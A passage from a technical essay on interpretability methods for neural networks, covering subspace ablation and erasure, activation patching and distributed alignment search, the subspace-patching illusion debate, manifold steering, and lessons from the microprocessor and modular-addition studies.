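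### Five explanations

**The year is also encoded in dimensions that the plot doesn't show.** The logit lens showed that each head's output has a spike at its own start year. Removing the first two principal components can leave such a spike almost intact. This would explain the PCA result. It would also explain the LEACE result if the label was a single number, but not if each year was its own category.

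**Other components carry the year.** Erasing the year from some heads leaves it intact in any others that attend to the start year. Hanna and colleagues report that patching the value vectors of the circuit's heads with the 01 prompt "entirely disrupts circuit performance", but they also ran the rest of the model on the 01 prompt, so no other component could supply the real year. When they ran only the circuit on the 01 prompt, the rest of the model didn't restore the correct answer. That test differs from erasure, though, because the circuit promoted years after 01, while an erased head promotes no particular year.

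**Later layers read the year nonlinearly.** LEACE makes the averages equal, but the vectors can still differ in other ways. For example, if a coordinate is always 0 for early years and is 1 or −1 equally often for late years, its average is 0 for both, but an MLP could still tell them apart by its absolute value. This explanation applies only to LEACE, because projection ablation makes the coordinates in the subspace constant, so they hold no information about the year.

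**Later layers compensate.** Self-repair may hide part of the loss.

The model may not use the years' order along the arc. The years may lie along an arc only because similar years have similar vectors, while the MLPs use other information.

These explanations can be true together. A set of experiments on the same prompts could separate them:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
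|---|---|---|
| Dimensions outside the plot | Erase one category per year instead of removing two directions | the score falls much further |
| Other components | Erase the year from the whole residual stream that MLP 8 reads, and from the heads after it | the score falls much further than when erasing it from the circuit's heads |
| Nonlinear reading | Replace the head outputs with their averages, and compare with LEACE | the averages do much more damage |
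| Compensation | Measure each later component's direct effect before and after the removal | some components favour valid years more than before |
| Order not used | Keep only the plotted directions and remove the rest | the model can no longer place the cutoff |

In the second experiment, it matters where one erases the year. From MLP 8 onwards, the residual stream also contains MLP outputs that make later years more likely. These outputs depend on the start year, so erasing the year from the residual stream after MLP 10 would delete part of the answer as well as the information the MLPs used to compute it.

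The experiment that keeps only the plotted directions is informative only alongside the one that removes them. If the model does well without these directions and badly with only them, the order they show is neither necessary nor sufficient for the task. If it does well both times, the year is available in two forms, either of which is enough. Both experiments should act on all the components that carry the year, because an untouched head could otherwise keep the score up.

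If removing a very large subspace caused a large drop in performance, we would learn little about where the model represents the year. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), which tests subspaces on the greater-than task, points out that a large subspace can trivially contain the target information along with many other kinds.

### A one-hot code without its two largest components

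The spikes show how little we can learn from a plot about what remains. Suppose there are five start years, 31 to 35, and a head writes a one-hot code of five numbers, with a 1 in the start year's position and 0 elsewhere. After centring, the code varies equally in four directions.

Stretching these vectors threefold along the slowest cosine from the five-item example and twofold along the next one puts 60% and 27% of the variance in those two directions. A PCA plot would then capture 87% of the variance and show the years in order along an arc, with no sign of a separate spike for each year.

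Projection ablation of both directions leaves these outputs:

| Start year | "31" | "32" | "33" | "34" | "35" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.38 | −0.12 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 32 | −0.12 | 0.82 | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 33 | 0.32 | −0.12 | 0.60 | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| 34 | 0.32 | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.82 | −0.12 |
| 35 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.12 | 0.38 |

The largest number in every row is still in the start year's own position, so a later layer can identify the year from the position of the peak. The margin is small for 31 and 35, but it grows with the number of years. With 97 years, removing the two slowest cosines lowers a spike of 1 by at most 4/97, or about 4%.

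Real heads can't write 97 spikes at right angles to each other in 64 dimensions, so their spikes overlap and the numbers would be less tidy. But this shows that a head could lose nearly everything visible in its PCA plot and still pass the year to the MLPs. Erasing the year as a single number would also leave the code largely intact, while erasing it with each year treated as its own category would remove the code completely.

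### When a removal does too much

If performance does drop, the model may have needed the information in the subspace, or the removal may have disturbed something else, since the same directions can also carry unrelated features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model counts the characters in a line, warns against assuming that a PCA subspace is dedicated to the features that define it.

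The experiments on parts of speech show how much the choice of method can matter. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method, removes directions in repeated rounds. After 20 rounds on BERT's vectors, it had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only mild effects up to layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. From the INLP results alone, a researcher could have concluded that BERT depends on parts of speech mainly in its middle layers.

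Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted the edits in order, from the first layer to the last, because editing one layer changes the vectors that reach the next. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same dimension. They compared LEACE with SAL, a method that gives the same guarantee but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The numbers are prediction errors in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

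| Condition | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random subspace removed | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Guessing from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

SAL and LEACE both remove all linearly available information about parts of speech, so the extra error under SAL must come from something else. Belrose and colleagues say that with SAL alone they would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech. LEACE adds less error, but it still left Pythia 6.9B worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing information about parts of speech can't fully explain that, since a model without it could still use token frequencies. Some of the error probably comes from giving later layers vectors unlike any they received in training.

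### Random directions of matched size

Removing a random subspace of the same dimension shows that losing a few directions does not in itself break the model. But like the control with random neurons, this control is easy to pass, because random directions usually hold little of the variance. Two random directions in a head's 64 dimensions hold about 3% on average, while the first two principal components may hold most of it. Removing those components then moves the vectors much further than removing random directions does, and could do more damage for that reason alone.

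A stricter control moves the vector by the same distance in a random direction. If $\delta(c) = c' - c$ is the change that the real removal makes and $r$ is a random vector of length 1, the control is

$$c_{\text{random}} = c + \|\delta(c)\|\, r.$$

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used matched directions of this kind to test whether a single direction controls which language a model answers in. For each layer, Srivastav applied PCA to the model's internal vectors for 20,000 pairs of sentences in two languages. From the top 150 components, he chose the one that best separated the languages, which is not necessarily the one with the most variance. He then steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to the residual stream, or ablated the direction with the projection formula.

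The results for English and Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B, a model with 24 layers, are shares of Chinese characters in the output:

| Intervention | Unchanged model | Language direction | Random direction, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering English prompts towards Chinese, layer 18 | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Steering Chinese prompts towards English, layer 18 | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |
| Ablating the direction on Chinese prompts, layer 24 | 0.890 | 0.176 | not reported |

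The steering results are convincing on this point. A push of the same size in a random direction hardly changes the language, so the size of the push can't explain the switch. Testing the switch both to and from Chinese also helps, because a damaged model might stop producing Chinese for many reasons but would be unlikely to start.

The ablation is the experiment that bears on whether the model needs the direction. It had no effect in the early and middle layers and a large effect at layer 24, the last one, where steering often made the model repeat itself. A matched random control would be most useful there, but Srivastav reports none for ablation. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablation at the last layer reduced the share of Chinese from 0.934 to 0.26, but when he steered with random directions as a control, they also caused some drift between languages in that model's late layers. He takes the incomplete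 effect of ablation as a sign that the model encodes language partly redundantly, much like the first explanation for the greater-than result.

Even a matched random direction may be too easy a comparison, because the vectors vary little along most random directions in a large space, and later layers may not respond to those directions. Other directions along which the component's output does vary, such as principal components with similar variance, would be a harder test. One can also check which predictions get worse. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, removing the leading principal components of the character count had a large effect only when the next token was a line break, which is where a model needs to know how long the line is.

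Controls are useful for negative results too, because "little change" can hide a small real effect. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports confidence intervals for both the chosen subspace and random ones. In one of its models, removing a subspace chosen with gradients lowered accuracy on the graph-hopping task by 0.6 ± 0.9 percentage points, and removing random subspaces lowered it by 0.4 ± 0.4. Similar figures for the PCA dimensions in GPT-2 would show how large an effect the greater-than experiment could have missed.

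## Replacing or moving a value within a subspace

Removing a subspace may hurt the model's performance only because of side effects. Replacing what is in the subspace is a stricter test, because the hypothesis then predicts a particular answer. If the first two principal components of the heads' outputs carry the start year, replacing the coordinates for 32 with those for 60 should move the cutoff to 60. General damage might lower the probability of valid years, but it is very unlikely to move the cutoff to whichever of the 97 start years we chose.

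### Patching a subspace

Call the prompt whose run we change the base, and the prompt that supplies the new value the source. Subspace patching uses the projection-ablation formula, with the source output in place of the average. It replaces the base output $c_b$ with

$$c' = c_b + VV^{\top}(c_s - c_b),$$

where $c_s$ is the same component's output on the source prompt and the columns of $V$ are the chosen directions. Inside the subspace the new vector matches the source, and outside it the vector still matches the base.

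In the earlier four-year example, a component writes (2, 0, 10) for the start year 20 and (4, 6, 10) for 60. Patching both principal directions from 60 into 20 gives (4, 6, 10), the normal output for 60. Patching only the first direction gives (6, 4, 10), which matches 60 along the first principal direction and 20 along the second. None of the four years produces that combination, so we might learn little about either year from how later layers respond to it.

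A failed replacement is therefore hard to interpret, because the subspace may not encode the year, the patch may have created an unusual mixture of activations, or an unpatched head may still be supplying 32.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

To score a replacement, we need to know what the answer should become. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with a named variable, gives the variable its value from the source prompt, and works out the algorithm's answer for the base prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the patched network gives that answer:

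$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y^*(b_i, s_i)\big].$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's top answer after patching, and $y^*(b_i, s_i)$ is the algorithm's answer for base $b_i$ when the variable is set to its value for source $s_i$. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) take a score of 100% to show that the algorithm is a faithful explanation under the interventions tested, but they say such a score is uncommon in practice.

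The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" shows how demanding the measure can be. The right answer is the second name, John. In a source sentence about Tom and Anna, the right answer might be the first name, Tom. If the subspace holds only the position of the right name, patching it should make the model answer "Mary". That is the right answer in neither sentence, so a patch that simply copied the source's answer would fail.

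IIA can be misleading in the greater-than task because many answers are correct. With a base of 60 and a source of 32, the patched model should name a year after 32. But an unpatched model names a year after 60, which is also after 32, so a patch that did nothing would score perfectly. To avoid this, one could use only sources much later than the base, or measure the cutoff at the source year directly.

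### Training a subspace for its effect

PCA chooses $V$ without looking at the model's answers. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns $V$ by gradient descent so that patching has the predicted effect. One can write the objective as

$$\min_{V}\; \mathbb{E}_{(b,s)}\Big[-\log p\big(y^*(b,s)\,\big|\,b,\; c_b \leftarrow c_b + VV^{\top}(c_s - c_b)\big)\Big], \qquad V^{\top}V = I.$$

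The steps are as follows:

1. Choose a component, a token position and the number of directions.
2. Run the network on a base and a source prompt, and patch the current subspace.
3. Compute the loss, which is low if the patched network gives the algorithm's answer a high probability.
4. Adjust $V$ to reduce the loss, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, and repeat with other pairs.
5. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

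Lieberum and colleagues pointed out that PCA can miss an important subspace if activations vary little within it, while DAS can find an artificial one. In GPT-2 small, a direction in the residual stream has 768 entries to adjust, so training may find one that changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how such a route can arise. Suppose a component writes two numbers. The first is −1 for early start years and 1 for late ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, and later layers would add it to the logit of late years if it ever changed. The model gets its real information about the year from somewhere else. Now patch from a late year, (1, 0), into an early one, (−1, 0):

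| Patched part | Output after patching | Change in the logit of late years |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | +1 |

The two outputs have coordinates of 0.71 and −0.71 on the diagonal. Patching adds the difference, 1.41, times the diagonal direction, or (1, 1). The first number changes because the diagonal tracks the year, and the second changes with it. Patching from early to late gives (0, −1) and lowers the logit by 1, so the diagonal appears to control the start year, even though the component contributes nothing to the answer in normal use.

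Makelov and colleagues write the misleading direction as

$$v_{\text{illusory}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

The activations on the two prompts differ along the disconnected direction, which has no effect on the output, but match along the dormant direction, which could affect it. If the difference is $\Delta$, patching adds $\tfrac{\Delta}{2}(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$, and only the dormant part affects later layers.

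The same arithmetic could also mean that the component contains two real channels for the year whose effects always cancel, since patching along the opposite diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives (0, −1) and lowers the logit by 1. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle. But their results suggest that such a pair of directions exists in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature, and they find it implausible that all these layers carry the feature in two cancelling forms.

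The illusion is likely to occur in MLP layers because many directions among their neurons are disconnected. In GPT-2 small, an MLP turns 3,072 activations into an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the Mary-and-John task and found a direction in one MLP's activations that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier circuit analysis had found that this layer contributes very little. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem. The component outputs in a PCA plot should also be less prone to it, because they come after the step that discards those dimensions. Later layers may still ignore some directions in these outputs.

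PCA also avoids the error in the two-number example. Only the first number varies, so PCA selects it, and patching it has no effect, which is correct. DAS could select the diagonal because patching along it changes the answer.

The illusion may also explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing layers where it doesn't seem to be stored. For example, a small change to one MLP's weights can make a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris". Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

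### The reply

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". In their view, these directions are facts about how the network's representations are laid out, and a good method should find them. Much of their argument concerns a small network that Makelov and colleagues used as an example. It copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

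The third unit does the copying. The first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives:

| Patched part | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Both the third unit and the diagonal produce exactly the right answer, so IIA would be 100% for both. High accuracy alone therefore can't rule out a dormant route.

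Makelov and colleagues tell the cases apart by splitting a direction into a part that the next weight matrix maps to zero and a part that affects its output, then patching along the second part only. If most of the effect disappears, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues show that the third unit fails this test. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the way to 5.

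The 20% depends on the length of that vector, which is about 0.45, whereas the patching formula calls for a length of 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vectors, and claim that this would make the apparent illusion larger. In this example it makes the illusion vanish, since the rescaled direction moves the output all the way to 5. But that doesn't rescue the test, because the disputed diagonal does no worse:

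| Direction | Output from the full direction | From the part that is read | From that part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Diagonal | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither version of the test distinguishes the real route from the dormant one, because this network's output depends on only one direction and a real signal already varies along it. The test works in the two-number example, where patching the part that later layers use changes nothing. It is therefore most convincing when a whole layer seems to contribute nothing, as in the Mary-and-John experiment.

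Wu and colleagues also doubt that the experiment found a working direction. At the disputed MLP layers, IIA was between 0.0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, and report values of around 85% in their own study of Alpaca, another language model, even on prompts unlike those used in training. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a graded measure, the fractional drop in the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. The low IIA is a fair objection to the claim that the direction controls the model's answer. It is a weaker objection to the warning about dormant routes, because a route that only shifts the logits could still mislead someone who uses a graded measure.

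Wu and colleagues treat high IIA, preferably on new kinds of prompt, as the main evidence for an algorithm. Makelov and colleagues also want evidence about the path from the subspace to the output. They present a direction for name position that met this standard, in a task where earlier work had already shown where in the model to look.

A useful check for both is to compare patching the subspace with patching a larger part that contains it. If patching two directions has a much larger effect than patching the whole component, the patch has usually either separated values that normally cancel or created a combination that normally never occurs. In the three-unit network, patching the first two units together reveals this problem with the diagonal, but patching the whole layer would not, because the layer includes the third unit.

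### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that a variable lies in a flat subspace. The earlier results on regions and nonlinear transformations suggest that some variables may not, so a more flexible method might find them. But a method can be so flexible that its success is meaningless. An alignment map is a function that translates between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the alignment maps can be arbitrarily powerful.

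A lookup table roughly illustrates why. Suppose every prompt produces a different vector at some layer. For each base and source, a sufficiently flexible map could store a vector that makes the later layers give the desired answer, and insert it whenever we "change the variable". IIA would then be perfect for any variable we chose, purely because of the vectors stored in the map.

Testing on new prompts would reveal whether a map had only memorised pairs, but not whether it had learned to solve the task itself. Powerful probes have a similar problem, since they can compute a property that the model never uses. This problem makes the gains from nonlinear methods in the 2025 benchmark competition hard to interpret.

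Restricting the map to rotations, as DAS does, prevents most of this, but the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without this assumption, we have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Patching results therefore depend on which maps the researcher allowed.

### Straight lines and curves

One way to limit a map is to fit it to the model's normal activations before testing any effects. This approach follows naturally from a PCA plot of an ordered variable, which shows a curve along which one could move the model's state.

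Moving an activation in a straight line between two points on a curve can take it outside the region where normal activations lie. In the earlier five-item arc, items 1 and 5 are at (−1.38, 0.62) and (1.38, 0.62), and item 3 is at (0, −0.76). The midpoint of items 1 and 5 is (0, 0.62), which matches item 3 in the first coordinate but items 1 and 5 in the second. On a circle of the seven days of the week, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as the days themselves.

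Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be two vectors, and let $s(u)$ be a curve that gives the vector at position $u$. The straight and curved paths are

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)h_0 + t h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big),$$

with $t$ going from 0 to 1. Both start and end at the same points if the curve passes through them. The second moves steadily in the variable, such as the day, and follows whatever bends the activations have.

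### Manifold steering

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", along with similar ones about months, letters and ages. The procedure acts on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after layer 28 of 32:

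1. Reduce the vectors to 64 principal components, and average those that share a right answer.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.
3. Choose a start and an end, such as Tuesday and Friday, and place 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line.
4. Insert each point into runs on 16 prompts, and record the probabilities of the possible answers.

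Along the curve, probability moved from each answer to the next, so the path from Tuesday to Friday passed through Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, probability often jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the middle it sometimes went mostly to unrelated tokens.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's normal answer probabilities and added up the steered outputs' distances from it. They also ran the procedure in reverse, choosing a path along the normal outputs and searching, from a straight line, for internal vectors that produce it. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean the path they found lay exactly on the activation curve.

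| Task | Distance from normal outputs, curve | Straight line | $R^2$ of the path found in reverse | $R^2$ of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to normal than steering along a straight line, but the comparison isn't quite even. The curved path changed the prompt's own vector only within the 64 principal components, while the straight path replaced the whole vector. Some of the difference could therefore come from overwriting information outside those components. A straight line within the same 64 components would be a better baseline.

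The orderly transitions are also less surprising because the curve passes exactly through the average vector for every answer, in an order that for letters and ages comes from the labels. Inserting the average vector for Wednesday four layers before the end should make the model output "Wednesday". Straight segments joining the same averages would therefore produce much the same sequence, and comparing them with the smooth curve would show whether the bends between the averages matter.

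The reverse search is better evidence because it did not use the activation curve. The searches for months, letters and ages included a small penalty on vectors whose length differed from that of the endpoints, and this penalty alone could favour a curved path. The weekday search had no such penalty and still reached 0.77.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a shape that Llama could have learned only from the prompt, not from word statistics in its training data. They assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a random walk over the grid as a long list of words. Moving along one axis of the fitted surface changed the predicted position on that axis and barely changed the position on the other. The word statistics of the list itself can still explain the grid. The researchers also tested a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, and distances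 along its internal and output curves correlated at 0.99. Part of that agreement is built in, because they computed the "outputs" from distances between internal vectors.

### Moving a distribution

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the small model Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly matched the distribution. As the mean went from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the model's internal vectors traced a curve. An intervention that moves a vector off such a curve can change something other than the intended quantity.

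Sarfati and colleagues then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. Moving along a straight line between the average vectors shifted the predicted mean to 500 but also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to 100. A variant that followed a series of linear probes instead of the activations preserved the spread only for means from about 300 to 500.

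However, the model also produces a large spread without intervention. When the numbers in the list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the predicted mean adapted quickly, while the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. The model's own path between the two states therefore also left the curve. The curve describes settled states with a fixed spread, so staying on it is right only if one wants to keep that spread. Curves are also hard to combine. Adding the path for a changing mean to the path for a changing spread predicted the vectors poorly when both changed.

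### Patching along principal components at layer 19

The steered variable in the weekday experiment is the answer itself. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, steered quantities that the model still had to turn into an answer. For temperature, they used prompts such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and kept enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance. They sorted the prompts into 5 to 10 groups by temperature, averaged each group, and placed 5 to 10 points on the straight line between each average and the next. At each point, they shifted the vector of one base prompt accordingly, added ", which is", and tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning".

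The probabilities changed smoothly and in a sensible order. Bhalla and colleagues report the same for ages, years, days and colours. In the colour task, the prompt gives a colour's numerical code and the model names the colour. The path consists of straight segments between neighbouring averages, so the result supports the idea that a smooth curve isn't necessary if the steps are short.

The experiments don't compare the path with one long straight line or with random directions of the same length. A subspace with 90% of the variance may also contain nearly everything that differs between the prompts, so the experiment on temperature doesn't locate it very precisely. The experiment on years tracked only the tokens from "17" to "21". This can show that the subspace controls the century, but not that it controls the finer differences the greater-than task needs.

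Curved paths may also help with traits that, unlike the weekdays, have no known order. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, used a nonlinear form of PCA to steer Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini on traits such as power-seeking. They report better results than with linear steering, especially where their measure of curvature was high. In artificial data with strong curvature, their method strayed about a third as far from the data as linear steering did. Because the traits have no known order, the experiments are better evidence about control than about what a particular curve represents.

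### Control without a matching computation

A successful replacement or steering experiment shows that the subspace can control the output. The model may still not compute with the shape we see there. To see how little is needed, place the seven weekdays evenly on a circle and store one vector for each day at that day's position. Let the logit of each day be 10 times the dot product of its stored vector with the current state. This readout does no arithmetic and has no rule for which day follows which. Moving from Monday to Thursday gives:

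| Path | Share of the path with Tuesday or Wednesday as top answer | Probability of Tuesday when the state points towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 67% | 96% |
| Straight line | 29% | 52% |

The answers change in order along the circle, while the straight line passes quickly through the middle days, with much less certainty. This resembles the contrast that Wurgaft and colleagues found in Llama, but a list of stored vectors is enough to produce it. Their results are equally compatible with a model that adds days by moving around the circle and one that works out the answer in some other way, then writes it in a form where neighbouring days are similar. They leave controlling intermediate variables, rather than outputs, to future work.

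The greater-than circuit would allow such a test, because the heads supply the start year and the MLPs then turn it into an answer. If patching the plotted coordinates from a prompt with start year 60 into one with start year 32 moved the cutoff to 60, the MLPs would have to be using the position along the arc. They could still be using a stored list of later years for each point on the arc.

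## Three tests of whether visible structure is the computation

Testing whether a visible structure is part of the computation requires either a system whose design is already known or an intervention that would give different results under two possible mechanisms. One study used a microprocessor, whose design is known, and two studies of arithmetic in transformers used such interventions.

### Lesions and components in a known chip

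*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Atari Video Game System. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so a simulator could show the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow to play the games, so they studied only how each one starts up.

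They first damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game:

| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Its transistors make up simple parts such as adders, which any program can use. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs probably belongs to a part that the other two games don't use while starting up. Someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors", a reading Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

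The lesions were also crude compared with the neuron experiments described earlier. A transistor stuck "on" sends false signals as well as failing to send true ones, and checking only whether a frame appears can't reveal partial damage.

For dimensionality reduction, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of PCA. It approximates a table of activity $X$, with one row per transistor and one column per time step, as

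$$X \approx WH, \qquad W, H \ge 0.$$

The rows of $H$ are a few activity patterns over time, and $W$ holds the amount of each pattern in each transistor's activity. Unlike principal components, the patterns combine only by addition and need not be orthogonal. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another its opposite phase, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

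All three signals are real and necessary to the chip. If the clock stopped, every game would fail, so the clock would also pass a causal test. But it would be the same for any program, and finding it does not explain how the chip decodes an instruction or adds two numbers. A component can match a real variable that the system needs and still leave the computation unexplained. Jonas and Kording give several reasons for the poor result: the start-up sequences exercised only a narrow part of what the chip can do, the method was linear although transistors are not, and it could not represent parts made of smaller parts.

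Judging transistors by what activates them worked no better. The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, and they know from the chip's design that none is directly related to that brightness.

### Replies to the microprocessor study

One reply is that the problem lies in damaging one part at a time. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network to play Space Invaders, with 12 inputs and 6 possible actions. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 and its 11 connections hardly changed the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. The altered neuron may have sent harmful signals, while the removed neuron sent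 none.

They then removed many combinations of neurons and gave each neuron its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Put the neurons in a random order, add them to the network one by one, and record how much the score changes when neuron $i$ joins the set $S$ of those before it. The Shapley value is the average over orders,

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{order}}\big[\text{score}(S \cup \{i\}) - \text{score}(S)\big].$$

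If either of two neurons is enough to earn 10 points, removing one alone doesn't lower the score, but each has a Shapley value of 5. Shapley values therefore correct an error in single lesions. Neuron 0 was the most important in the network by this measure. But the method still gives only one number per neuron, and a better ranking of the chip's transistors wouldn't show that some of them form an adder.

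Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue more generally in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that interventions test causes, while understanding comes from first breaking a behaviour down into the steps it requires. Jonas and Kording partly agree. They write that lesioning the chip would have been more meaningful if it had been repeating a single operation, and that anyone who knew processors contain adders could have searched for one.

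A simple test of that hypothesis would be to change a number in a register just before an addition and check whether the result changes by the right amount. Jonas and Kording didn't run this kind of test, so their experiments don't show that replacing a specific value would fail on the chip. They do show that lesions and components found without a hypothesis can look informative but explain little. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) also recommends trying methods on known systems, in its case for research on tinnitus.

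### Circles that a network uses to add

In some small neural networks, the visible geometry is the mechanism. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. A circle suits this task because the numbers return to 0 after 112, just as a full turn returns to its starting point.

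Take a clock with 12 positions, so that each step is 30 degrees. August is at position 8, or 240 degrees, and six months are another 180 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or position 2, February. To rotate, a network needs products of the coordinates of the two angles $A$ and $B$:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B.$$

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the clock and found that some networks use a different one, which they call the pizza. It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which has the coordinates

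$$\cos\tfrac{A-B}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{A+B}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{A+B}{2}\Big).$$

On a 12-position clock, the midpoint of two numbers lies on a line through the centre that depends only on the remainder when their sum is divided by 12. The midpoint of 3 and 5 and the midpoint of 2 and 6 both lie towards 4. The midpoint of 9 and 11, whose sum of 20 also leaves a remainder of 8, lies on the same line but on the other side of the centre. The network therefore has to identify the line, whichever side the point is on. The midpoint's distance from the centre varies, and for 1 and 7 the midpoint is the centre itself, which gives no direction. Using several circles on which the numbers advance at different speeds avoids this gap.

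A plot of the numbers would show a circle in both kinds of network. So even when a network does compute with a circle, the shape doesn't determine which algorithm it runs.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025) that language models also represent weekdays and months in circles. After intervening on the circles, they concluded that the models compute with them. The results from small transformers made it natural to guess that a language model finds the month six months after August by moving halfway round the circle of months.

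### Base-10 addition in Llama

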